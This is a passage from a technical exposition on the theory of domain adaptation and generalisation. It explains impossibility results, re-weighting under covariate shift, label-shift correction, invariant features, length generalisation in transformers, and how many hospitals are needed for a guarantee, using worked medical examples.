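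The two domains have no points in common, but Ben-David and colleagues note that a tiny overlap would not change the result. Suppose one source case in a million is an even number. A training set of 10,000 source cases then has a 99% chance of containing no even numbers, and for a larger training set we can make the overlap rarer.

The two-world argument also shows that no method can use the unlabelled target points to do better. Suppose the source is the same in both worlds, but the even points all have the label 1 in world 1 and the label 0 in world 2. A method then receives the same data in both worlds, although the correct predictions for the even points are opposite. The paper's second theorem generalises this construction to every hypothesis class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs. However similar the source and target inputs are required to be, there are a source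 and a target that meet the requirement and on which every method can fail. For any method and any amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data, some labelling satisfies covariate shift but gives the method an error of at least 50% with probability at least 1/2.

Assuming a small joint error would solve the problem. In world 2 every point has the label 0, so the joint error is 0, whereas in world 1 it is 0.999. A developer with good reason to expect a small joint error can rule out world 1 and use the rule that fits the source. The theorem shows that small joint error is necessary in the sense that the other two assumptions guarantee nothing without it, although a method may still succeed by luck.

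The first theorem keeps the assumption of small joint error but drops the assumption that source and target inputs are similar. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 up to 0.97, label 0 from 0.97 to 0.99, and label 1 from 0.99 to 1. The target inputs all lie between 0.99 and 1, interleaved with the source points there.

- In world 1 every target label is 1. The rule that always answers 1 has an error of 2% in the source and 0% in the target.
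- In world 2 every target label is 0. The rule with its cut-off at 0.97 has an error of 1% in the source and 0% in the target.

In both worlds, covariate shift holds and the joint error is at most 2%, so some rule predicts well in both domains. But the two candidate rules disagree on every target case, and the developer has no target labels to decide between them. Similar inputs are necessary here because they would prevent the target from concentrating on a hundredth of the source.

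Earlier work had proved that similar inputs and small joint error are sufficient together, even for the simplest learning method. Covariate shift cannot replace either condition, and it is unnecessary when both hold. It is a weak assumption for X-rays because it restricts hospital B's labels only for images that also occur at hospital A, and two hospitals will practically never record exactly the same image. Any diagnoses at B would therefore be consistent with covariate shift.

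### Three hypotheses are enough

In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that almost any hypothesis class, however small, can fail in this way. Their setting makes the developer's task easy in most respects. Some hypothesis in the class is correct on every input, and the developer sees the correct label of every input in the training set. The inputs form an infinite list, and the developer succeeds by finding the correct hypothesis.

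The theorem applies to any class of at least three distinct yes-or-no hypotheses and any number $M$. It states that for some training set of $M$ inputs, every learning method misses at least one hypothesis in the class when that hypothesis is true. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle.

1. Pick three of the hypotheses. There are only two possible labels, so at every input at least two of the three agree.
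2. Three hypotheses form three pairs, and by step 1 every input is a point of agreement for at least one pair. Three finite sets cannot cover an infinite one. So some pair, $f$ and $g$, agrees on infinitely many inputs.
3. Choose $M$ of those inputs as the training set. They have the same labels whether $f$ or $g$ is true.
4. The method returns the same predictor in both cases. Since $f$ and $g$ differ somewhere, the predictor cannot equal both.

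Suppose a test gives each patient a whole-number score with no upper limit, and the developers consider three rules, which predict pneumonia for scores above 50, above 100 or above 150. If every patient at hospital A scores above 150, they all have pneumonia and all three rules fit the data perfectly. Data from a million more such patients would not help the developers choose between the rules.

When a developer chooses among three rules using data from 10,000 patients at one hospital, the bound for a finite class puts the chosen rule's expected error within 0.7 percentage points of the best rule's. The single-domain no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out such a guarantee once the developer restricts the hypothesis class and aims only to come close to its best member. That restriction is not enough in a new domain. In this example, the developer can still pick the wrong rule there, even though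 the class has only three members and one of them is perfect. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee has to describe both the class and how the observed inputs relate to the unobserved ones.

There is an exception when the only hypotheses are a rule and its exact opposite, because a single label decides between them. The theorem also needs infinitely many inputs, but for a finite number $N$, the same counting shows that two of any three rules must agree on at least $N/3$ of the inputs. With twenty yes-or-no findings and any three rules, the developers could observe 349,526 of the 1,048,576 kinds of patient and still be unable to separate two of the rules.

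The theorem still allows learning to succeed along some sequences of training sets. If the order in which inputs arrive is fixed and the class is finite, the data eventually identify the true hypothesis, because any two hypotheses differ on some input and that input eventually arrives. But an unfavourable order can delay that input for arbitrarily long.

A method can also have the right answer without any way to show it, which is a problem for anyone who has to give a guarantee. Suppose the candidates are "nobody is sick" and, for each patient, "only this patient is sick". If nobody is sick, a method that answers "nobody" until it sees a sick patient is correct from the start. But after any finite number of healthy patients, infinitely many of the other candidates still fit the data.

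### Approximate success and random samples

A hospital can tolerate some errors, so Yang and colleagues also prove a version that allows them. Suppose 12% of hospital B's patients score between 51 and 100. The rules "above 50" and "above 100" disagree on exactly these patients, so any predictor is wrong on at least 6% of B's patients under one of the two rules. In general, if every input has some chance of occurring in the target domain, there is a positive error level that no training-set size can rule out in advance. This level may be tiny: if the rules disagreed on only 0.1% of B's patients, the unavoidable error would be 0.05%, which many hospitals would accept.

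The theorem above lets an adversary pick the training inputs. With a random sample from the source, the outcome depends on whether the source contains the cases on which the hypotheses disagree. Suppose there are $k$ hypotheses and every pair disagrees on at least a fraction $\alpha$ of source cases. In Yang and colleagues' proof, the chance that $n$ random cases fail to separate some pair is at most

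$$k(k-1)(1-\alpha)^n.$$

For three hypotheses and 95% confidence, about 4,800 cases are enough if $\alpha$ is one in a thousand. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, the formula gives about 4.8 million. If $\alpha$ is zero, no number of cases is enough, even when the source contains infinitely many different inputs.

### Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

In practice, a language model that fits five-digit addition perfectly often fails on six-digit numbers. Researchers call success on inputs longer than those in training *length generalisation*. Yang and colleagues treat it as a special case in which the training set contains every input up to some length.

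Two possible rules for labelling strings of the letters a and b are "yes if the string contains at least nine a's" and "always no". They agree on all 510 strings of one to eight letters, so a developer who has labelled those strings cannot find out which rule is correct by collecting more strings of the same lengths. The shortest string that can distinguish the rules is nine a's in a row.

A guarantee is possible if we assume that one small machine labels both the short and the long strings. A finite automaton reads a string letter by letter and is always in one of a fixed number of states. If the true rule is an automaton with at most $q$ states, its labels for all strings of up to $2q-2$ letters determine it, according to a 2025 result that Yang and colleagues cite. The rule about nine a's needs ten states, so strings of up to 18 letters are enough. But this bound applies only when the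 inputs arrive in order of length. Yang and colleagues prove that for any infinite class of hypotheses, another order can make the required amount of training grow faster than any function chosen in advance. A guarantee for longer inputs therefore does not imply one for harder theorems or longer plans.

For transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, derive a bound that combines the number and the length of the training examples. Two transformers that agree on every string up to a certain length $C$ agree on all strings. With $N$ random training strings of length up to $K$, drawn from an alphabet of $s$ letters, the error on longer strings is at most a constant divided by

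$$N \cdot \Pr\!\left[\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\right],$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)$ is the number of successes in $K$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$. Below length $C$ this probability is zero and the bound is vacuous. The table gives the calculation for two letters and an invented $C$ of 20.

| Maximum training length $K$ | Training strings needed, relative to the minimum |
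|---|---|
| 19 | No number is enough for the guarantee |
| 20 | 1,048,576 times |
| 25 | 490 times |
| 30 | 20 times |
| 40 | 1.8 times |

Doubling the length from 20 to 40 helps as much as multiplying the number of strings by about 590,000. Henry and colleagues' experiments also support the prediction that a few long strings can be more useful than many short ones. The theorem applies to a simplified transformer without the usual information about word positions, and its $C$ grows exponentially with features of the model and its alphabet, so the theorem can't give a usable number for a commercial language model.

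Other evidence suggests that more training on short inputs often doesn't help. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) reports that in many cases neither model size nor the number of examples determines whether a model handles longer inputs. In an experiment in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), performance on longer inputs peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's parameters small, the peak came later, at 44,000 steps, but one of the scores still fell to almost half its maximum by the end of training.

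### Smooth curves that part outside the training range

One might hope that nature avoids such traps because real relationships are smooth and simple. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, test this hope with two very well-behaved functions. One is $\sin x$. The other is the polynomial

$$x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!},$$

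which approximates it near zero. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ they typically differ by about 0.0016. At $2\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9, and at $3\pi$ the values are 0 and about 796.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a neural network on points of the sine curve between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Its relative error was 0.3% in that range and 156% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. They then gave an identical network $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$, which built in the assumption that the curve repeats. This network's error was 0.3% in both ranges, but it would have been almost 100% if the true function had been the polynomial. The network succeeded because of that assumption, which the training data could not confirm.

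Here, unlike in the two worlds of adults and children, more data from the same range can eventually help, because the curves are not exactly equal within that range. If the measurements contain noise of size $\sigma$ and the curves typically differ by $\varepsilon$, Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test on $n$ points can identify the true curve with a probability above $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon/2\sigma)$ in both cases, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With noise of 0.1, that limit is 60% for 1,000 points and 99% for 100,000. But a polynomial with more terms would fit the sine even more closely, and no amount of data from the range can rule out other functions that equal the sine exactly inside the range and differ from it outside.

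Aguilar and colleagues use the example to separate their result from the classical no-free-lunch theorems. Assuming smoothness gets around the classical theorems, because nearby inputs then have similar labels, but it can't rule out either curve here because both are smooth. Data from just beyond the range does help. In 300 trials with four candidate models, standard cross-validation inside the range selected the periodic model 244 times, while a small validation set from just outside the range selected it every time.

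### Are the worst cases artificial?

The theorems show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are, and no hospital resembles the example in which odd and even numbers have opposite labels. The choice of training set can also help the developer. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any list of hypotheses, some order of the inputs separates the first $m$ hypotheses by stage $m$. The theorems are therefore no evidence that a particular classifier will fail at hospital B.

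But a training set can be harmful even without an adversary, because ordinary circumstances also determine which inputs are missing. For example, a hospital may treat only adults, or long documents may be expensive to label. Indistinguishable predictors also arise in ordinary development. According to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), models with similar validation accuracy can differ substantially on data from elsewhere, even when only the random seed (the number that determines the computer's random choices) differed in training.

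Aguilar and colleagues studied images of lymph-node tissue from hospitals that stain their samples differently. They trained a network on images from three hospitals and measured how often it scored a random tumour image above a random normal one. It did so 99.8% of the time for those three hospitals and 75.4% for another. Converting all images to a common stain first raised the figure at the new hospital to 98.4%, while a random recolouring of the same mathematical form lowered it to 63.1%. The correction worked because the hospitals' images differed largely in staining, which the developers knew from outside the training labels.

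*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested seven theories of what transformers can do against experiments. Small transformers that learned to decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s could also do so for longer strings, although some of the theories classed the task as hard. They failed to fit even the training data when the task was to decide whether the number of 1s is odd. Which tasks carried over to longer inputs also depended on how the network represented the position of each symbol. No theory predicted all the results, but predictions of failure were right much more often than predictions of success.

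The objection that real hospitals are not like that is therefore some reason to be less pessimistic about a particular system, but it cannot support a guarantee. Anyone who dismisses the world in which the children's labels are reversed is assuming something about how the two domains are related, probably reasonably. Ben-David and colleagues want such an assumption to be mathematically precise, to imply a bound on the error, and to be something an expert in the field can judge. The objection meets at most the last of these requirements.

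## Choosing an assumption when unlabelled data from the new domain exist

Suppose hospital B sends the developers several thousand X-rays with patients' ages but no diagnoses. The developers can see how B's inputs differ from A's, but they still need an assumption about B's labels. Common choices are covariate shift with overlap, similar inputs with a small joint error, and label shift. Each assumption leads to a different calculation, and these calculations can give different results for the same X-rays.

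### Re-weighting the source patients

If covariate shift holds and A has data on every kind of patient that B treats (overlap), the developers can estimate the error at B from A's test patients, as in the earlier example of lung scars. They count each patient $w(x)$ times, where $w(x)$ is the density ratio, or how many times more common such patients are at B:

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq y_i].$$

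Its expected value is $\mathrm{err}_B(h)$, because multiplying by the ratio turns A's frequencies into B's.

Suppose 2% of A's 10,000 labelled test patients are over 80, compared with 40% of B's patients, and the two hospitals' patients are alike within each age group. Each older patient then gets a weight of 0.40/0.02 = 20, and each younger one gets a weight of 0.60/0.98 ≈ 0.61. If the classifier is wrong on 30 of the 200 older patients and 392 of the 9,800 younger ones, its error at A is 4.2% and its weighted error is 8.4%.

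That estimate depends heavily on 200 people. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{83{,}673} \approx 1{,}200,$$

so the 10,000 cases are worth about 1,200. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that the fraction $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ approaches $1/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ as the sample grows. The formula is an approximation that ignores where the mistakes fall. Here older patients have a much higher error rate, and the weighted error is about as variable as a plain test on 640 of B's patients.

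Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turn this into a guarantee. If no weight exceeds $M$, then with confidence $1-\delta$

$$\mathrm{err}_B(h) \le \text{weighted error} + \frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With $M = 20$ and $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 8.4$, the margin at 95% confidence is 7.5 percentage points, so the error at B is at most 15.9%. A bound that uses only $M$ would have a margin of 24 points. For hospital A, the same 10,000 patients give a margin of 1.2 points.

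A clinician can defend the covariate shift assumption if the recorded inputs include everything that differs between the two hospitals' patients and affects the diagnosis. Under this assumption, an 85-year-old with a given X-ray is equally likely to have pneumonia at either hospital. That may be false if many of hospital B's older patients live in nursing homes, where pneumonia is more common, and the records don't include where patients live.

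Overlap is often easier to judge, because the rules for which cases enter the training data can show whether it holds. Cortes and colleagues mention lenders, who know about defaults only among the customers they granted credit. If a lender has always refused people below some income, reweighting the data cannot make up for the missing repayment records.

Another guarantee needs no re-weighting. If every kind of case is at most $M$ times as common at B as at A, then $\mathrm{err}_B(h) \le M\,\mathrm{err}_A(h)$ (Ben-David, 2012, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*). With $M = 20$, an error of 0.1% at A ensures at most 2% at B, but the 4.2% error in the example ensures only at most 84%. When some error at A is unavoidable, as with patients whose X-rays are ambiguous, the bound may never become useful.

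### When a few patients carry most of the weight

A bounded density ratio is a strong requirement, as Cortes and colleagues show with an example. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed with the same mean in both domains, but its standard deviation is 1 in the source and 10 in the target. The source sample then includes very few points far from the mean, and these get very large weights. In a sample of $n$ points, the weight of the most extreme one is on the order of $n^{0.99}$, so a few points can determine which rule the method picks.

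The guarantee for unbounded weights requires $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ to be finite. If the source and target data both follow bell curves, the source's standard deviation must be more than about 71% of the target's. In an experiment with two-dimensional data, re-weighting worked when the source's standard deviation was 75% of the target's. When it was 30%, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points.

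Recording more features makes the problem worse. Suppose the hospitals differ slightly in each of $k$ independent features, and each feature alone would give $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 1.2$. Together they give $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 1.2^k$. With 20 such features, 10,000 patients have an effective sample size of about 260, and with 50, about one. Maia Polo and Vicente therefore recommend reducing the number of features before re-weighting. But dropping features can break the covariate shift assumption even if it holds for the full record. Suppose the probability of pneumonia depends on age as well as on the X-ray, and B's patients are older. If the developers drop age, the same X-ray implies a different probability at B.

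The developers also have to estimate the weights. They can count patients over 80, but estimating how many times more common a particular X-ray is at B is much harder. According to *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025), the standard approach of plugging in estimated weights is highly sensitive to errors in them. "Doubly robust" methods combine the weights with a separate model of how labels depend on inputs. The paper proves a finite-sample bound that depends on the product of the two estimation errors, which can be small even when each estimate is only moderately good.

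Another remedy is to cap large weights. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) caps a related quantity that is easier to estimate, converts it back to a density ratio, and proves that the resulting predictor improves with more data at an optimal or near-optimal rate. But a crude cap can make the estimated error too low. In the age example, limiting the older patients' weight to 5 would reduce the estimated error at B from 8.4% to 3.9%, below the error at A. If the developers also rescaled the weights to average 1, the estimate would be 5.6%. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) studies guarantees for ratios estimated by a neural network, and describes the same collapse of the effective sample size when a few weights are very large.

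If overlap fails altogether, only further assumptions can help. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) considers a source that lacks one combination of label and background. For example, hospital A might have no sick patients X-rayed on a portable machine. The paper shows that accurate prediction at B is still possible with an "anchor set", roughly a group of inputs that only one of the subpopulations can produce. The paper does not cover a background that is completely new at B, such as a third type of machine.

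### Similar inputs and one rule that works in both hospitals

Ben-David and colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains*, need neither covariate shift nor a density ratio. They measure the distance between the two sets of inputs only by what the hypothesis class can detect. Take any two rules $h$ and $h'$ in the class and compare how often they disagree at A and at B. The distance $d$ is twice the largest gap:

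$$d = 2\,\sup_{h,h'}\Big|\Pr_A[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_B[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|.$$

With $\lambda$ for the joint error, every rule $h$ in the class satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_B(h) \le \mathrm{err}_A(h) + \tfrac12 d + \lambda.$$

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the rule that achieves the joint error.

1. If $h$ is wrong about a patient at B, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree. So $\mathrm{err}_B(h) \le \mathrm{err}_B(h^*) + \Pr_B[h\neq h^*]$.
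2. By the definition of $d$, the rules disagree at B at most $\tfrac12 d$ more often than at A.
3. Whenever they disagree at A, one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_A[h\neq h^*] \le \mathrm{err}_A(h) + \mathrm{err}_A(h^*)$.
4. Adding these up gives the bound, because $\mathrm{err}_A(h^*) + \mathrm{err}_B(h^*) = \lambda$.

The bound can be useful for rules that predict pneumonia when a blood marker is above some level. Suppose the marker is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at A and from 4 to 104 at B. Any two of these rules disagree on an interval of marker levels, and the probability of any interval differs by at most 4 percentage points between the hospitals, so $\tfrac12 d$ is 4 points. If one rule is wrong on 2% of patients at A and 3% at B, the joint error is at most 5%. A rule with an error of 5% at A then has an error of at most 5 + 4 + 5 = 14% at B.

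Suppose instead that the marker at B runs from 95 to 195, with everything else unchanged. Half the distance is then 95 points and the bound is 105%, so it guarantees nothing. The classifier may still be right about almost everyone at B, for instance if nearly all patients with a marker above 95 have pneumonia. The same problem can easily arise with image classifiers. If B prints its name on every X-ray and two networks in the class disagree exactly when that name appears, half the distance is 100 points, even if the name is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

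Unlabelled X-rays are enough to estimate the distance, but the guarantee may need a great many. For a class of VC dimension $v$ and $m$ unlabelled cases from each hospital, the theorem adds a margin of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For the marker rules, $v = 1$, and 10,000 cases from each hospital give a margin of 19 percentage points at 95% confidence. A margin of 2 points requires about 1.3 million cases from each. In practice, developers train a classifier to tell the two hospitals' inputs apart and calculate the distance from its mistakes. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most hypothesis classes. A worse one makes the hospitals look more alike than they are, so the calculated distance is too low to use in the bound.

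The joint error is a bigger obstacle, since estimating it requires labelled target data (Feng and Tian, 2024, *Lecture 2*). Someone has to argue that it is small from knowledge of the task. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of spam filters, where users receive different mail but generally agree on what is spam. Radiologists could argue similarly that the signs of pneumonia are the same at both hospitals. But the hypothesis class must also contain a rule that is accurate at both, and a radiologist's ability to read both hospitals' images well doesn't show that a small network could do the same. A stricter definition of pneumonia at B would also raise the joint error, even if the X-rays stayed the same.

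The theorem bounds the error of a classifier trained on A's data but doesn't adapt the classifier to B. Ben-David therefore describes such results as showing when domain adaptation is not needed.

### Correcting for a change in how common the disease is

Under label shift, the sick and the healthy each look the same at both hospitals, so the classifier's rates of missed cases and false alarms do not change. In the earlier outbreak example these rates were 14% and 4%, and 10% of A's patients were sick. If a share $q$ of B's patients is sick, the classifier will flag

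$$0.86\,q + 0.04\,(1-q) = 0.04 + 0.82\,q$$

of them. If it flags 36.8% of B's patients, $q$ must be 40%, and its error at B is $0.4 \times 14\% + 0.6 \times 4\% = 8\%$. The developers have calculated this without a single diagnosis from B.

With more than two labels, this becomes a set of linear equations. The coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label. Lipton and colleagues study this method and credit the same estimator to epidemiology work going back to 1966. Besides label shift, the method requires that every diagnosis that occurs at B also occurs at A, and that the confusion matrix is invertible, so that only one set of disease rates fits the classifier's answers. The developers can check invertibility on A's data. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, as long as its answers depend on the true label.

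However, a weak classifier makes the correction less precise. If we estimate the flagged share from 2,000 of B's patients, its standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. Dividing by 0.82 gives a standard error of 1.3 points for $q$. For a classifier that flagged 50% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, the divisor would be 0.10 and the standard error would be 11 points. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove also grows as the classifier weakens, but it contains an unspecified constant, so it can't provide a percentage for a safety claim.

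The estimated rates also give weights for retraining. In the outbreak, each sick patient from A gets a weight of $0.4/0.1 = 4$ and each healthy one gets $0.6/0.9 \approx 0.67$. With these weights, the effective sample size is half the actual one, a much larger fraction than in the age example.

Label shift is easiest to justify when the training set was deliberately balanced. If the developers drew equal numbers of sick and healthy patients at random from one hospital's records, label shift holds by construction when they use the classifier on that hospital's ordinary patients. The assumption is harder to justify in an outbreak, because a new germ may be causing disease that looks different on X-rays.

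When the assumption is false, the method still returns a plausible estimate. Suppose 10% of B's patients are sick, as at A, but B's scanner makes healthy lungs look hazy, which raises the false alarm rate to 20%. The classifier then flags 26.6% of patients, and the developers conclude that 27.6% are sick and that the error rate is 6.8%, when it is actually 19.4%.

Assuming covariate shift would also give different estimates for the outbreak. For simplicity, we treat whether the classifier flags a patient as the only input. At A, about 70% of flagged patients and 1.6% of the others have pneumonia. If those probabilities stayed the same at B, where the classifier flags 36.8%, then 27% of patients would be sick and the error would be 12%. Under label shift, the figures were 40% and 8%. Both pairs fit the unlabelled data perfectly, so choosing between the assumptions requires knowing why more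 patients are being flagged.

### Two tasks with the same data and opposite results

Ben-David and colleagues show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* how badly re-weighting can go wrong. In their simpler version of the earlier example, the source label is 0 for inputs between 0.97 and 0.99 and 1 for all other inputs, and all target inputs lie between 0.99 and 1. Here the points are not interleaved, so the same input can occur in both domains.

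The threshold rule that fits the source best cuts off at 0.97, so it predicts 0 for every target case. Re-weighting concentrates on the source cases between 0.99 and 1, all labelled 1, so it selects the rule that always predicts 1. With plentiful data, the target errors are as follows.

| Task | Target labels | Error of the unweighted rule | Error after re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 7 | All 1 | 100% | 0% |
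| Example 8 | All 0 | 0% | 100% |

The labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases are the same in both tasks, so the developer cannot tell from these cases whether re-weighting will help. The joint error is small in both tasks, but the distance is large, and the distance-plus-joint-error bound exceeds 100%.

Example 8 does not refute the guarantee for re-weighting, because covariate shift fails there. Inputs between 0.99 and 1 have the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target. The interleaved version restores covariate shift but removes the overlap between source and target, so no density ratio exists for the target points. Some re-weighting methods still run on such data, because they only match how often inputs fall into each interval, but they would have no guarantee.

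### Features that look the same in both hospitals

The distance-plus-joint-error bound has inspired another strategy for when the hospitals' X-rays differ. The developers can train a network to turn the X-rays into features that have the same distribution at both hospitals, while keeping the error at A low. One popular method trains a second network to predict which hospital each case came from, and trains the first network to make the second one fail. The error at A and the distance both become small, but the joint error can grow unnoticed.

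*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which computing a feature raises the lowest possible sum of source and target errors from 0 to 1. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and labelled 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and labelled 1 below 1.5. On the original inputs, the rule "1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is perfect in both domains. The feature is computed by adding 1 to every negative input and subtracting 1 from every positive one.

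The feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both domains, so its distribution doesn't distinguish them. But at every feature value, the source and target labels are opposite. For example, the source input −0.25, with label 1, and the target input 1.75, with label 0, both become 0.75. Any rule based on the feature is therefore right in exactly one domain at each value, so its error rates in the two domains sum to 100%, and a rule that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target case.

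Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, construct a case where a good feature and a bad one look equally good. In a hospital version of this case, each X-ray has two features, a shadow on the lung and the machine that took it. A shadow always means pneumonia. At hospital A, the old machine took all the X-rays with shadows and the new machine took all the others. At hospital B, the new machine took all the X-rays with shadows and the old machine took all the others. At each hospital, half of the X-rays show a shadow and half come from the old machine.

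Both features therefore have the same distribution at the two hospitals, and each predicts A's diagnoses perfectly. A rule based on the shadow also gets every diagnosis right at B, while one based on the machine gets them all wrong. Covariate shift holds for the two features together, but there is no overlap, because A has no X-ray that combines a shadow with the new machine. Any radiologist would pick the shadow, using knowledge that is not in the data.

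Matching features also conflicts with label shift. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier based on them flags the same share $r$ of patients as sick at each. Suppose 10% of A's patients and 40% of B's are sick. The error at each hospital is at least the gap between $r$ and the share of its patients who are sick, so the two errors sum to at least 30%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind, which gives only 4.6% here; they acknowledge that it may not be the tightest.

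They also trained such networks to recognise handwritten digits and house numbers, using datasets that differ in how often each digit occurs. In all four source-target pairs shown, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined. Training accuracy on the source kept improving, so a developer who monitored only that would have continued training.

Zhao and colleagues propose a bound that replaces the joint error with the difference between the two domains' labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. The bound is valid only if the hypothesis class contains the true labelling rules, a condition missing from their theorem as stated. Without it, low source error and similar inputs do not guarantee low target error, even under covariate shift. In the earlier example with interleaved odd and even points, the source error and the labelling difference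 are both zero and the domains are almost indistinguishable, yet a threshold that fits the source is wrong on at least 99.9% of target cases.

### How much data even strong assumptions require

Suppose covariate shift holds and no kind of patient is more than twice as common at B as at A. The developers also know a hypothesis class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect rule for B. In a single hospital, such a small class would need only modest amounts of data. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that adaptation can still require a sample that grows with the number of possible inputs. For a domain with $N$ possible inputs, there is a class for which no method can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ unless the labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases together number at least

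$$\sqrt{(1 - 2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,N}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, twenty yes-or-no findings require at least 916 cases, forty about 940,000 and sixty about 960 million. Images would require too many cases to collect. The proof uses the task of deciding which of two samples came from the same source as a third. If the inputs have no other structure, only repeated inputs can connect the samples. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely once the sample size reaches roughly the square root of the number of possible inputs.

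The difficulty arises because the class has a perfect rule for B but perhaps not for A, which may treat kinds of patient that B never sees. If the class contains a perfect rule for A, source data alone are enough, because the developers can drive the error at A towards zero and the error at B is at most twice the error at A. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which most of the large sample can be unlabelled, and the number of labelled cases needed falls back to the usual number for the class's VC dimension.

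Assuming that similar patients tend to have similar diagnoses helps too. In a version that Ben-David presents, few patients lie near the boundaries between sick and healthy. If covariate shift and overlap also hold, the developers can give each of B's patients the diagnosis of the most similar patient at A, and the error has a bound that does not depend on the number of possible inputs. But the part of the bound that shrinks with more data is proportional to $n^{-1/(k+1)}$ for $n$ patients and $k$ features. With ten features, halving that part takes 2,048 times as many patients.

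The developers can also treat such predicted diagnoses as labels and use them to train or select another model. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) proves that a model selected this way is nearly as good as the best candidate if the predicted labels are accurate enough. Their accuracy again depends on how the domains are related.

*When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) notes that without labelled target data there is no straightforward way to detect that adaptation has failed. Even a few diagnoses from B can reveal a large failure. With the hazy scanner, for example, the label-shift correction predicts about 14 mistakes among 200 of B's patients, but the classifier would make about 39.

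## Choosing an assumption when several earlier domains are all there is

Developers often want to offer a classifier to hospitals from which they have no data, not even unlabelled X-rays. They do have labelled data from several earlier hospitals, so their task is domain generalisation. The usual assumption is that earlier and future hospitals are independent random draws from one population of hospitals. The sample size is then the number of hospitals, so a developer with data on a million patients from ten hospitals has a sample of ten.

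### Ten successes out of ten

Suppose the classifier is finished, and call a hospital "bad" if the error there exceeds 10%. The developers draw ten hospitals at random and test so many patients at each that they know its error almost exactly. None of the ten is bad. If a share $\gamma$ of the population is bad, the chance of this result is $(1-\gamma)^{10}$. It falls to 5% at

$$\gamma = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%.$$

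The developers can therefore be 95% confident that at most 26% of hospitals are bad. Testing more patients at the same ten hospitals would not change this limit. To lower it to 5%, they need to test 59 hospitals and find none bad, or 93 if one is bad. To lower it to 1%, they need 299 with none bad.

A guarantee about the average error across hospitals also requires many hospitals. Each hospital's error lies between 0 and 1, so the formula for patients in a single hospital still applies if the number of hospitals replaces the number of patients. With ten hospitals, the margin is 39 percentage points.

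In practice, the developers also have to estimate the error at each hospital. A simple way to account for this is to split the 5% risk of a wrong conclusion equally between the draw of hospitals and the draws of patients. They then need 72 hospitals, and with 2,000 test patients at each, the margin of error is 4.5 percentage points if it has to hold at all 72 at once. If the classifier is wrong on at most 5.5% of the test patients at each of the 72 hospitals, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that its error is at most 10% in at least 95% of all hospitals.

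All of this depends on how the hospitals were chosen. Developers can make the assumption true by picking hospitals at random from a complete list, but most work with hospitals that volunteered. Ten hospitals from one chain, with the same scanners and protocols, may provide little more information than one. The assumption is even harder to justify across time. A hospital could treat its last ten winters as draws from a population of winters, but a winter with a new virus would not belong to that population.

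The bad 5% is also a share of hospitals, not of patients. If those hospitals are the largest, they may treat far more than 5% of all patients.

### Choosing the predictor with the same hospitals

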